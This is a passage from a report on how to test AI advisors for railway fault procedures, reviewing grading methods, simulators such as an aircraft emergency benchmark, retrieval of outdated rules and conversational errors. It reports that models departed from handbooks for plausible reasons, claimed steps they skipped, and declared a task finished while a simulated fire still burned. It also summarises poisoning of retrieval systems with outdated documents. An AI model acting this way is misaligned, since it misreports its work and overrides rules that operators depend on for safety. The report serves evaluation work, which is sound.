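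| Escalation | None, correctly | None, correctly | Needless refusal |
| Stated confidence (Brier score) | 95% (0.90) | 80% (0.04) | 60% (0.36) |
| Time until the answer appears | 14 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time to a usable answer | Never | 20 seconds | Never |
| Successes in three runs | 0 | 2 | 0 |

ROUGE-1 ranks the only correct answer last. The step and order scores do not distinguish Override from Examine, and the forbidden-action count does not distinguish Examine from Wait. Wait appears fastest but never becomes usable. If the cause is a wagon, there is no track circuit fault to repair, and trains could stand there until somebody thinks to look.

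The weighted score correctly puts Examine first but ranks Override well above Wait, even though Override could produce a green signal in front of a wagon and Wait only causes delay. The penalty for a forbidden action would have to exceed 12 points to reverse that order, and a tester who chose five would not have known this without trying an example. The gate passes only Examine, and the forbidden-action count then identifies Override as the dangerous one of the two failures.

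Examine also failed one of its three runs, in which it left out the question to the driver. Its success rate is 67%, but its observed pass^3 for this scenario is 0.

### Programs and experts as graders

The scorer has to decide whether "find out what its driver can see" means the same as "ask the driver whether the line looks clear". The scorer can be a program with fixed checks, experts in railway operation, or another language model.

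Fixed checks take few resources to run and always give the same result for the same answer. They work well for module names, issue numbers and response times, but poorly for free text. A program that searched for "override" would catch the Override answer but would also fail a correct answer that warned "never ask for an override". Developers can avoid this by making the advisor return each step in separate fields for the person, action and equipment. But an advisor can then fail on format alone, as may have happened to some systems in Huang et al.'s test of metro door plans.

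Operating experts can recognise a correct paraphrase or a procedure that would not work in practice, but they need preparation. *DispatchMAS* (2025), a test of simulated emergency calls, trained its four physician raters on practice cases and did not tell them which version of the system they were rating. Railway graders should also work independently, for the same reasons as the experts who check the reference procedures.

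Experts miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A railway expert who reads an answer and marks it "satisfactory" may do no better, so experts should also check the answer against the list of steps and forbidden actions.

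### How well do model judges agree with people?

A language-model judge follows grading instructions to give an answer a mark or a verdict. It can recognise paraphrases and grade thousands of answers, so it is attractive for repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues used one for their railway questions, but justified this with earlier studies of general language tasks, not with a comparison against railway experts.

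The closest large test on written procedures is fairly encouraging. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find critical failures in everyday instructions, meaning errors or omissions that would stop the user from reaching the goal. Across 200 examples, five models agreed with the majority of three human graders in 76.5% to 83.0% of cases, while individual human graders agreed with the others in 84.7% to 88.5%.

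These figures probably overstate how well the same judges would do on railway faults, because the human graders were not specialists and the researchers excluded procedures that required specialist knowledge. Even with those procedures excluded, GPT 5, the best judge, passed about one in six of the procedures that most human graders had failed. Chang and colleagues say their method does not replace expert review where safety is critical.

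The human graders also needed training. In early trials, many either counted every difference from the reference as critical or missed obvious failures in fluent text. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.59 after the researchers improved the training and selected the best graders.

Studies of more specialised material are less favourable. Papalexakis, Chen and Dong (2025), in *Towards Building a Foundation AI Model for Railway Safety*, generated questions and answers from US railway safety documents and found that model judges strongly favoured superficial writing style over content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. Some of their rulings looked professional but contained basic legal errors, and the marks a model gave differed substantially from the human examiners'. Neither study covered fault procedures,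 but a model judge could show the same bias towards an advisor that writes fluently in the language of the rule book.

Judges also disagree about which answers are dangerous. *HandsOnAid* (2026) used four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade a first-aid assistant's answers to 41 questions. For one version of the assistant, at least one judge flagged a dangerous error in 16 answers, but all four did so in only six. At least one judge must have been wrong about each of the other ten. A railway that used a single judge could report very different numbers of dangerous answers depending on which model it chose.

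A judge can agree with the experts on most answers and still miss every dangerous one. If 95 out of 100 answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Testers should also report how many of the dangerous answers the judge caught.

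### Steps that are missing

Judges are worst at noticing what an answer leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested this on medical notes written from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a version with one fact removed, added or altered, and tested the judges on 495 of them. A judge that detected the error would score the flawed note lower, while one that guessed would rank the pair correctly half the time.

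Eight judge designs ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the error was an added or altered fact, with ties counted as half correct. When the error was a missing fact, they ranked only 50% to 63% correctly. Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times and rewriting its instructions all failed to produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to detect because, unlike wrong statements, they give the judge no text to examine.

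This is a serious weakness for grading advice, because omissions may be the more common danger. They made up most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*. A judge could be good at spotting a forbidden action in a railway procedure and still pass an answer that never tells the signaller to have the line examined.

Judges did better when they worked through a list instead of answering the open question "is anything missing?" One system first extracted the facts from the consultation, then checked separately whether the note contained each one. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow a similar process, with more time to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. These results are much better than those of the original judges, but the best method still missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes.

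The reference procedure already lists the steps an answer should contain, so railway testers can ask the judge about one step at a time. For example, they can ask whether the answer includes having the signaller ask the driver if the line looks clear. They should also require the judge to quote the relevant words, so that a program can check that those words appear in the answer.

Testers can measure how well a judge detects missing steps by deleting one critical step from each of a set of correct answers and counting how many deletions the judge finds. The set should include answers that mention the missing step elsewhere, because both of Fox and colleagues' improved methods failed on those. For example, an answer might omit the instruction to question the driver but later include the phrase "once the driver has confirmed that the line looks clear". A judge could easily mark the step as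 present, and a signaller in a hurry might assume that somebody had already asked.

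## What does a simulator reveal that a written answer does not?

A written answer is tested before anyone acts on it, so it can pass even if it omits an instruction that might be needed later. In the red-signal scenario, the answer called Examine passed the gate. It required the signaller to keep other trains back until the driver reported that nothing was on the line, but it included no instruction for a driver who found a wagon.

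A simulator is a program that tracks the state of the equipment, updates it after each action and returns only the readings that a real user would see, so the fault can develop during the test. If the driver finds a wagon on the line, the advisor has to deal with it. If the signaller lets the driver pass the red signal without first asking whether the line looks clear, the program records a broken rule at that moment, and the run fails even if the line turns out to be empty.

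Nobody seems to have published a test that presents a railway fault advisor with faults that develop in this way. The closest detailed precedent is AeroCopilotBench, the aircraft test that Yuan and colleagues published in August 2026.

### A fire that kept burning

The tasks come from the manufacturers' handbooks for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. These handbooks correspond to a railway's type-specific manuals. Yuan and colleagues turned the handbooks' emergency procedures into 12 scenario templates, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire. They then varied details like which engine had failed or how the switches were set to produce 73 tasks.

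The tasks contain 259 safety constraints, which apply 40 rules. After an engine failure in the Cessna, for example, the copilot must first set the best glide speed. In the Piper, it must never shut down the working engine.

The simulated cockpit has instruments the model can read, controls it can operate and hidden conditions it can neither read nor set. For example, whether a fire is still burning is hidden, and the fire goes out only when the controls are in the positions the handbook requires. The model acts through 12 software tools. Four are for listing the equipment, reading an instrument, setting a control and declaring the task finished, and the other eight look up information such as weather and regulations. The simulator rejects impossible settings but carries out dangerous ones and records them.

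In one Cessna task, the model had to put out an electrical fire by cutting all electrical power, closing the cabin vents, turning off the heating and air, and using the extinguisher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did all of this except switch off the standby battery, reasoning that it should probably stay armed for normal operation. So the fire kept burning, and the warning was still lit at all five later checks. The model guessed that the light might stay on until a reset. It then opened the vents, restored the power and declared the task finished. By then it had broken safety rules five times.

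As a written answer, this run would have looked nearly complete, because it contained six of the seven groups of actions needed to put out the fire. The handbook also calls for opening the vents and restoring power once the fire is out. These steps became violations only because of the earlier omission, and a grader checking each step separately could easily miss that.

### How the 12 models performed

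Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task, and 1,024 of the 2,628 runs succeeded. Success rates ranged from 12.3% for Qwen3.5-122B to 72.6% for GPT-5.6-sol.

Of the 1,604 failed runs, 66.6% met every critical goal but left other required items undone, and another 32.2% missed at least one critical goal. The models were told in their instructions that normal readings did not mean the procedure was complete, but stopping early was still the most common failure. The simulator finds these omissions by checking the final position of each control. This avoids a weakness Fox and colleagues found in language-model judges, which often overlook missing text.

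The remaining 1.2% of failures, about 19 runs, finished the task but broke a safety rule on the way. A test that checked only the final state would have passed them. This figure excludes unsafe runs that also left the task unfinished, such as the electrical fire, so violations were more common than it suggests. On a railway, final-state checks would probably miss more violations, because a train that passes a red signal without permission ends up in the same place as an authorised train if the line happens to be clear.

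GPT-5.6-sol's pass^3 of 53.4% means that it passed 39 of the 73 tasks on all three runs. The 38.3% expected from equally hard tasks would have been only 28. Its success rates for each type of emergency show where most of the difference came from:

| Emergency | Tasks | Success rate | Tasks expected to pass all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna, engine fire | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Piper, engine failure in flight | 12 | 97.2% | 11.0 |
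| Piper, alternator failure | 5 | 93.3% | 4.1 |
| Cessna, landing without engine power | 8 | 91.7% | 6.2 |
| Piper, engine failure during take-off | 11 | 90.9% | 8.3 |
| Cessna, engine restart in flight | 10 | 73.3% | 3.9 |
| Piper, propeller overspeed | 2 | 66.7% | 0.6 |
| Cessna, electrical fire | 10 | 46.7% | 1.0 |
| Piper, emergency landing-gear extension | 3 | 44.4% | 0.3 |
| Cessna, voltage fault | 4 | 41.7% | 0.3 |
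| Cessna, engine failure just after take-off | 2 | 33.3% | 0.1 |
| Piper, engine fire | 4 | 8.3% | 0.0 |

The last column multiplies the number of tasks by the cube of the success rate. Its unrounded values add up to 37.7 tasks, or 51.6%. The remaining task or so could come from differences within a type, or from chance.

The two engine-fire rows matter for railways that run several classes of train. GPT-5.6-sol handled an engine fire correctly in all six runs on the Cessna but in only one of 12 on the Piper. The tasks differ in more than the aircraft, but a good result with one type-specific manual is clearly weak evidence that an advisor will do well with another.

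Repeating each task also revealed differences in consistency between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-max had almost the same success rate, but Gemini's pass^3 was 42.5% and Qwen's was 50.7%. Across all the models, 30.6% of the combinations of model and task produced both successes and failures, so the result of a single run would have depended on luck in those cases.

Nobody appears to have published AeroCopilotBench scores for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. The match with GPT-5.6-sol's aircraft score is a coincidence. The improvement suggests that newer models would also do better in the cockpit, but not by how much or in which emergencies.

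### Knowing the rules and applying them

Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models a written test of 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. The models answered 74.4% to 89.2% of the questions correctly, but succeeded in 12.3% to 58.9% of their simulator runs. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same on the written test, at 86.3% and 85.9%. In the simulator, Qwen succeeded in 18.7% of runs and DeepSeek in 46.1%.

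A separate written test, *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), gave a similar result. It tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly about airport ground operations and regulations. A compressed version of Qwen3.5-122B scored 77.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.7%, a difference within the margin of error. In the simulated cockpit, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 12.3% of runs and Gemini in 59.4%. The comparison is rough because the written test used a compressed version of Qwen and covered different subject matter, but the written scores gave almost no indication of how the two models would compare in an emergency.

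Only part of the gap can be attributed to the simulator. A multiple-choice question shows the right answer among the options and requires only one decision. If each of ten independent decisions had an 89% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 31% of the time, even without a cockpit to operate.

A fairer comparison would have each model write out the full procedure for the same 73 emergencies, then score the text against the same goals and safety rules. The difference between that score and the simulator score would show how much difficulty the changing readings cause. A railway could run the same comparison with its own fault scenarios.

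Written questions are still an easy way to reject a poor model early, and they can expose mistakes in the test. Brooker and Hughes found two wrong entries in their answer key because the models almost unanimously chose a different option.

### What the cockpit leaves out

The models in AeroCopilotBench had to recall the handbook procedures from memory. A railway advisor that uses RAG would retrieve procedures from the manual, which should reduce omissions. But it might retrieve the wrong manual, a failure that the aircraft test could not detect.

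The models also operated the controls, whereas a railway advisor has to get a person to do it. The simulated captain gave one instruction at the start and never intervened after that, and the models were instructed to act without asking the captain questions. This removed much of an advisor's job, such as finding out what the driver can see, noticing that a step has not happened and deciding when to refer the matter to someone else.

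τ²-bench (2025), a successor to *τ-bench*, compared how well models fix a problem themselves with how well they guide someone else through fixing it. Its tasks involve repairing a customer's phone service. In one version, the model controlled both the company's systems and the phone. In the other, it had to tell a simulated customer what to do with the phone. Success fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini when they had to guide the customer.

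Both models are old, and a phone fault is much less urgent than a train fault, so subtracting 20 points from an aircraft score would not reliably predict a railway score. The direction of the effect still matters, because a railway that tested its advisor by letting it operate a simulated cab directly would probably overestimate how well it could guide a driver.

τ²-bench has a gap of its own, because its phone tasks score only the final state. A customer who temporarily switches off the wrong setting usually does no harm, but a signaller who temporarily gives the wrong permission might. A railway test would need the simulated person from τ²-bench and the record of violations from AeroCopilotBench.

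### Signalling, trains and time

For every section of line, a railway simulator has to record both whether a vehicle is there and what the signaller's screen shows. In the red-signal scenario, the screen looks the same with or without the wagon. A simulator that recorded only the display could not represent a failed track circuit or a wrong-side failure.

The simulator also needs the positions of points and signals, and each train's speed, traction, brakes and isolated equipment. An advisor could repeat the Bletchley brake problem only if the simulator tracked isolations from one cab to the other.

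The simulator needs a clock too. AeroCopilotBench limits each run to 48 turns, but on a railway the time each answer takes also matters. If an advisor takes 20 seconds to reply to a driver approaching a neutral section, the train should be 20 seconds closer when the reply arrives.

Existing simulators supply some of these parts. Flatland is an open-source simulator for research on railway traffic control. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) describes how it divides the track into cells, moves time forward in steps and tracks which cells trains occupy. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) uses Flatland to test a method in which trains negotiate short reservations of track. The method resolved all five test scenarios, each of which ended in deadlock under the simple baseline.

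This shows that Flatland can be used to reproduce disruptions and compare ways of handling them, but it provides no evidence about fault procedures, because a plan can avoid deadlock and still break the rules. Ließner and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not cover real signalling, timetables or users.

AI4REALNET, a European research project, has adapted the railway simulator Flatland for tests with people and added programs that inject failures and cyberattacks. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's summary on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across railways, power grids and air traffic control, but gives no scores for advice on railway faults.

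A simulated interlocking would be more useful than Flatland's cells for testing advice on movements, because it would hold a signal at red for the same reasons as the real equipment. DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's track, already has one, called PRESIM. In a company presentation, Becher (2025) describes it as compulsory for planning interlockings and training signallers. The presentation lists joint lessons for signallers and drivers, with a link to a train simulator, among PRESIM's present and future uses. With that link, an instruction given in the signal box could change what happens in the cab.

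Testers would also have to check that the simulator behaves like the real line. The German researchers Ullrich, Hillmann and Kretzschmar (2025) studied a related problem for the in-cab signalling system ETCS. They selected commissioning tests with DB InfraGO's experts and examined how to move them from the field to a laboratory. A railway could create the same faults in the simulator and on real equipment during a line closure, then compare the indications.

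### Messages between driver and signaller

The driver and signaller cannot see each other's displays, so the simulator should pass information between them only through messages. DB InfraGO has a training tool that does this for digital written orders. It generates a train number and an access code, which a trainee driver enters in a separate training application to retrieve the order. The driver also enters a location, and the person acting as signaller accepts or rejects it. A tester could enter the wrong location and see whether an AI advisor tells the signaller to reject it.

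Testers can also inject errors taken from real conversations. RailSafe's *Comms Sense* (2026), an Australian safety bulletin, describes a driver who gave a signal's number as "3.22" instead of "Sierra 3.22". Other signals in the area had similar numbers, so the signaller could have confused them. An advisor that received the shortened number should ask for the full one before recommending any movement.

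Several training and monitoring projects address related problems. Thomas, Grippenkoven and Michaelsen (2017) describe a game in which the player sets points and signals, handles equipment faults and talks to drivers and repair staff. Kirsten (2019), in *Spracherkennung für Trainingszwecke*, presents a German online course that uses speech recognition to help learners practise safety messages between drivers and signallers. In Britain, RSSB's *Using artificial intelligence to improve the monitoring and evaluation of safety-critical communications* reports that AI could check such messages in service. A similar checker could score conversations in a simulator, but testers would first need to compare its scores with those given by experienced staff.

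Drivers have to watch the line, so they may prefer to speak to an advisor, but speech adds another source of error. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on 278 tasks similar to those in τ-bench. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice systems completed 31% to 51% with clear speech, and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. The text and voice systems used different models, so speech may not account for the whole difference. Still, a railway that plans to use a spoken advisor should test it with cab noise rather than rely on results from typed questions.

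### A simulated person who makes mistakes

A language model can play the driver or signaller, but it is likely to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 customer-service tasks in τ-bench. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely objected when the AI agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier and inflated the agent's success rate. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

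A simulated driver with these habits would give the train class, speed and every fault code in the first message, so the test would never show whether the advisor knew what to ask. The choice of model to play the driver matters too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

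Putting most of a simulated person's situation into software can make that person more reliable. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer has a simulated phone, with 30 functions for reading or changing its state. When asked what the phone shows, the customer has to check it instead of inventing an answer. Reviewers found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of these conversations, compared with 40% and 47% in two older sets of tasks without such functions.

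Three of the 50 phone conversations still contained an error that made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect advisor would fail 6% of its runs, and its pass^3 would average about 83% (0.94³) if the errors occurred independently. Before a railway could verify a very high success rate with a simulated driver this unreliable, testers would have to inspect the failed runs and repeat any that the simulated driver had spoiled by accident.

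Deliberate mistakes should therefore come from a script. A tester could write three versions of the red-signal scenario. In the first, the driver carries out every instruction correctly. In the second, the driver does not answer for four minutes while another train approaches. In the third, the driver mishears the signal number but repeats back what they heard, which gives the advisor a chance to notice the error and have the signaller correct it. With everything else kept the same, repeated runs of each version would show how much each kind of behaviour reduced the advisor's success.

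## In what ways does the advice go wrong?

An AI advisor can retrieve the wrong text, depart from the right procedure, or mishandle what the user says or leaves out. Researchers have studied retrieval errors most closely and tested remedies that prevent many of them. Reasoned departures from a rule are more worrying because, in the aircraft test, stronger models made nearly as many of them as weaker ones, and each came with a plausible explanation.

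### Retrieving the wrong text

Suppose a driver has to isolate the brakes on one vehicle of a passenger train. RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), module TW1 of the Rule Book, lets the train continue under certain conditions, which include running 10 mph (15 km/h) below its permitted speed. Some classes of train keep their full brake power with a vehicle isolated, so they do not have to slow down. TW1 relies on each train operator's instructions to name these classes. An advisor that retrieved the page for the wrong class could tell the driver to continue at full speed with too little braking, while citing a genuine document.

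*Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with ship systems at the company Fincantieri. Its system has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, and many procedures share the same symptoms. The search often failed to rank the right text first and sometimes missed it altogether.

One existing test method would suit railways. It used 25 sets of symptoms and four versions of the question for each. The questions used either the manual's terms or vaguer synonyms, and either named the document or left it out. Railway testers could likewise name the train class in some questions and omit it from others. When the class is missing and the manuals differ between classes, the advisor should ask for it.

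The system can retrieve the wrong passage from the right document. TW1 allows a train of 10 to 14 vehicles to run with the brakes isolated on two of them, provided it meets the same conditions, including the lower speed. The module gives the conditions first, then a table of permitted numbers. If the system has stored them as separate passages and retrieves only the table, it can correctly advise the driver of a 12-vehicle train that two isolated vehicles are acceptable but omit the speed restriction. The driver may then run at 100 mph where the limit should be 90.

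This kind of gap is hard to detect automatically. *Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* (2026) points out that a passage can end with a full stop and look complete but still lack a precondition. A check for broken sentences would therefore miss the gap in the brake table.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) also reports problems with tables, in an assistant for engineers who consult European train-control specifications, one of which is 701 pages long. Testers gave the lowest of four ratings to 44% of answers in the first release, 30% in the second and 15% in the third. For the third release, the team stored each table separately with its caption and a short, manually written overview, but they also changed the language model, so the effect of the new storage method is unclear.

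The remaining bad answers came mainly from questions that required combining rules from distant parts of the specifications. TW1 poses the same difficulty, because it refers the reader to another module, TW5, if the isolated vehicle is at the front or back of the train. Russo and colleagues used small models. A stronger one would probably make better use of the passages it received, but it still could not apply a condition that the search had missed.

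*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes a way to expose these faults without writing a reference answer for every question. The method is to alter the stored documents and check whether the answer changes as it should. Moving the boundary between two passages should not change the answer, changing a relevant fact should change it, and removing the evidence should lead the system to admit uncertainty. Across five datasets and more than 28,000 altered cases, the systems failed this check 4.9% to 10.2% of the time, depending on the dataset.

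### Two issues of the same rule

RSSB published Issue 22 of TW1 in March 2026, and it came into force on 6 June. Until then, staff still had to follow Issue 21. An advisor that always chose the newest file would have applied Issue 22 too early.

This mistake is easy to make because the cover states that Issue 22 supersedes Issue 21 "with effect from 07/03/2026" and gives the June date separately. A program that used the first date to retire the old issue would also have switched three months early. After 6 June the opposite mistake became possible, because any copy of Issue 21 left in the document store could supply an outdated rule.

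A small test on building regulations produced the same kind of error. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a RAG system 18 days before some amendments took effect. With each of the two larger document collections, the system answered one of five scored questions by presenting a future provision as already in force. It had found the right document but left the start date out of its answer. Five questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

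Older versions cause more confusion when several remain in the store. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked 20 questions about particular versions of software documentation. An ordinary RAG system answered only 55% correctly because its search mixed similar passages from different versions.

The search can also miss the document that replaces a rule. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a notice that a software flaw had been fixed ranked 420th of 2,300 documents. The notice described a new release and shared few words with the question about the flaw, so the system answered that the flaw was still there. The search could miss a railway notice that amended "section 4.4" without mentioning brakes for the same reason.

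An outdated document can override a model's correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance or rules had changed. They first asked each model the questions without documents, then repeated the ones it had answered correctly, this time with an outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

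The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Two older models, from the Llama and Qwen families, abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers when the prompt only included the outdated document. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned. Railway developers will usually want such an instruction, because the rule book should override a model's memory, but the instruction also makes retrieving the wrong issue of the rule book more harmful.

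*ContextNest* (2026) tests for reliance on outdated documents, using old versions of six documents, each contradicting the current one on five facts, and 30 questions about those facts. Railway testers could instead use successive issues of real rule documents and ask each question twice, with a date before the change and a date after it. In TW1, a black line in the margin marks each changed rule, so testers can quickly find suitable clauses on the printed page.

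### Departing from the procedure

In AeroCopilotBench, the models had to handle simulated aircraft emergencies from memory. Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs by four of the models: Qwen3.7-max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B. They developed six labels for the failures, and one run could receive several. The railway equivalents below are invented.

| Label | What the model did | Railway equivalent |
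|---|---|---|
| Missing critical step | Never performed or mentioned a required step in any run of that type of emergency | Never tells the signaller to ask the driver whether the line looks clear |
| Reasoned deviation | Gave a reason for an action that conflicts with the handbook | Tells the driver of a repaired train to clear the line, although a rescue train is on its way |
| Acting against feedback | Read a warning but carried on regardless | Recommends sending the next train after a driver has reported a wagon |
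| Execution drift | Listed a step and then skipped it, or claimed to have done it | Treats the line as examined when nobody has examined it |
| Inconsistent execution | Left out a step that it performed in another run, without explanation | Includes the question to the driver on Monday and omits it on Tuesday |
| Misreading | Misjudged an instrument, a system's state or the instructions | Treats a current brake fault as an old message |

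Inconsistent execution appeared in 54.4% of the failed runs and reasoned deviation in 39.1%.

When a model omitted a step, Yuan and colleagues also checked its other two runs of the same task. Across the benchmark's 12 models, the share of omitted steps that the model had performed in at least one of those runs ranged from 44.4% to 89.2%. It was 88% for GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model. Many omissions therefore did not come from a complete lack of knowledge, and comparing the steps across repeated runs would expose them.

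The 557 runs contained 1,580 unmet goals and broken safety rules. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, the number with no visible explanation fell from 526 to 114, but the number with an explanation (reasoned deviations) stayed between 117 and 164.

Several models made the same mistake for the same stated reason. During an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook requires an open cowl flap, which lets air flow around the engine. Three of the four models closed it to starve the fire of oxygen. Qwen3.7-max failed 11 of its 12 runs on this emergency and gave that reason in all 11. During a voltage fault in the Cessna, the handbook requires the crew to switch off a set of electronics. All four models sometimes did not switch it off, on the grounds that it was essential for navigation and communication.

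Both reasons make sense as general knowledge, but they conflict with the handbook for that aircraft. Yuan and colleagues found four types of emergency, covering 20 tasks, in which at least three models shared a reason of this kind. Across all 12 models, when a model's overall success rate was ten percentage points higher, its success rate was on average only 3.8 points higher on these 20 tasks, compared with 12.3 points higher on the other 53.

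The two groups make up the whole benchmark, so their average slope, weighted by the number of tasks, has to be 1. A low slope in one group therefore means a higher one in the other. To account for this, the researchers also selected 20 comparison tasks that the four weakest models had found about as hard as the tasks with shared reasons, with a success rate of around 5% on each set. The slope for the comparison tasks was 1.42. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 80% of its runs on them, but in only 40% on the tasks with shared reasons.

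This is good evidence that general improvement helped less on these tasks, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers identified the tasks by reading failures from four of the same 12 models, so the low scores are partly a result of how the tasks were selected. Half of the tasks also involve the same emergency, the Cessna electrical fire, which nine models never handled successfully.

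The railway example in the table involves the same conflict between common sense and a specific rule. Moving the repaired train would free the line and get passengers going again, but the Rule Book forbids it once a rescue has been arranged, unless everyone concerned agrees.

Testers should look for rules like this, where common sense suggests the wrong action. They can run each scenario with and without the relevant clause in the prompt to see whether supplying the rule prevents the mistake. AeroCopilotBench does not show this because its models had no handbook text. A second version of the scenario, in which nobody has arranged a rescue, would show whether the advisor was applying the rule or refusing every movement.

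### Mishandling the conversation

There is much less evidence about how advisors perform in conversation. The railway tests described so far do not report how often advisors accepted false statements, and AeroCopilotBench did not let its models ask for missing facts.

A driver's question may rest on a false premise. Under TW1, if the brakes stop a train unexpectedly, the driver must first check the warning and protection equipment in the cab. If that was not the cause, the driver must find out whether the guard or a passenger applied the brakes and, if neither did, check that the train is complete. Suppose the train has come apart, but the driver writes: "A passenger has pulled the alarm. How do I reset it?" An advisor that only explained the reset would be accepting the driver's mistake, while vehicles might be standing on the line behind. It should first ask the driver to confirm that the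 alarm has operated.

Models that follow an outdated document may also follow a mistaken user, but Ahmed and colleagues' figures do not measure this. Testers can measure it by writing a true and a false version of the user's message and including a cab reading that contradicts the false one. The advisor should answer the true version directly and question the false one.

A missing fact can be just as important. If a driver definitely sees a broken rail, TW1 requires the signaller to stop trains from passing over it. If the driver only feels a lurch, the signaller must have the line examined. A signaller who writes "the driver reports a track defect" has not given the advisor enough information to tell which requirement applies. If the advisor assumes a lurch, it could recommend sending a train to examine a broken rail. The test is to leave out how the driver noticed the defect and give credit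 only if the advisor asks.

A RAG system may treat missing information as a negative answer instead of asking for it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the documents did not cover a company's fundraising, but the system answered that the company had raised no money. A railway advisor could similarly conclude that no obstruction had been reported on a line because its documents did not mention one.

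More recently, *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google document-search service, running Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 200 questions about Chinese official documents. The documents only partly answered 13 of the questions, and a correct reply had to make clear which part was missing. The service received full marks on six of those 13.

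The test also showed that citing sources does not guarantee a correct answer. Seven of the service's answers were wrong even though they cited an average of 13 documents each. One gave a district's allowance for certain doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan, when the figure in the source was 200,000.

An invented reference is easier to catch than a real one that does not support the advice. Section 4 of TW1 ends at 4.6, so a program could reject a citation to section 4.7. If the cited section exists, someone has to check each step of the advice against it.

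Invented information may also be less common than other errors. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted an assistant's errors into four types. Unsupported additions made up 4%, missed documents 19% and incomplete answers 24%. The remaining half or so were mistakes in copying an exact value, such as a command or version number. On a railway, the equivalent would be a wrong signal number or speed.

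Sometimes the advisor should not give a procedure at all. At Bletchley, where no rule covered the movement, an advisor could have combined the rules for passing red signals with those for wrong-direction movements and produced an official-looking procedure. Russo and colleagues' system invented more when the retrieved passages did not match the question, and rewording the question did not always help. IDAS-LLM can fall back on answering from memory, which creates a similar risk.

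Developers can test escalation by removing the governing clause from the document store and asking the question again. The advisor should then refer the decision to the right person. Developers should also restore the clause and check that the advisor goes back to giving the procedure.

### Which failures matter most

This ranking starts with the worst failures, which can endanger a train without giving the user any reason to doubt the answer. The order is a judgement based on the examples above, because no accident statistics exist for these advisors.

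| Rank | Failure | Possible consequence | How easily could the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepting a false premise | Vehicles left on a line that staff believe is clear | Very hard, because the user believes it too |
| 2 | Reasoned departure from a rule | A repaired train moves while a rescue train approaches | Hard, because the reason sounds sensible |
| 3 | Answering when escalation is due | A train moves over an impossible route | Hard, because the user has no rule to compare |
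| 4 | Omitting a critical step | A train passes a red signal without a check of the line ahead | Hard, unless the user remembers the step |
| 5 | Not asking for a missing fact | A train runs over a broken rail | Possible, if the answer states its assumption |
| 6 | Using half a passage | A train runs too fast for its brakes | Possible, if the user opens the source |
| 7 | Using the manual for another class | Too little braking, or a long delay | Fairly easy, if the answer shows the class |
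| 8 | Using the wrong issue | Depends on what changed | Fairly easy, if the answer shows the issue and its start date |
| 9 | Inventing a reference | Lost time, or worse if the advice is also wrong | Easy, if the user tries to open it |

The order could change with the fault. An outdated issue would rank much higher if the new one had corrected a dangerous instruction.

### What the tested remedies leave

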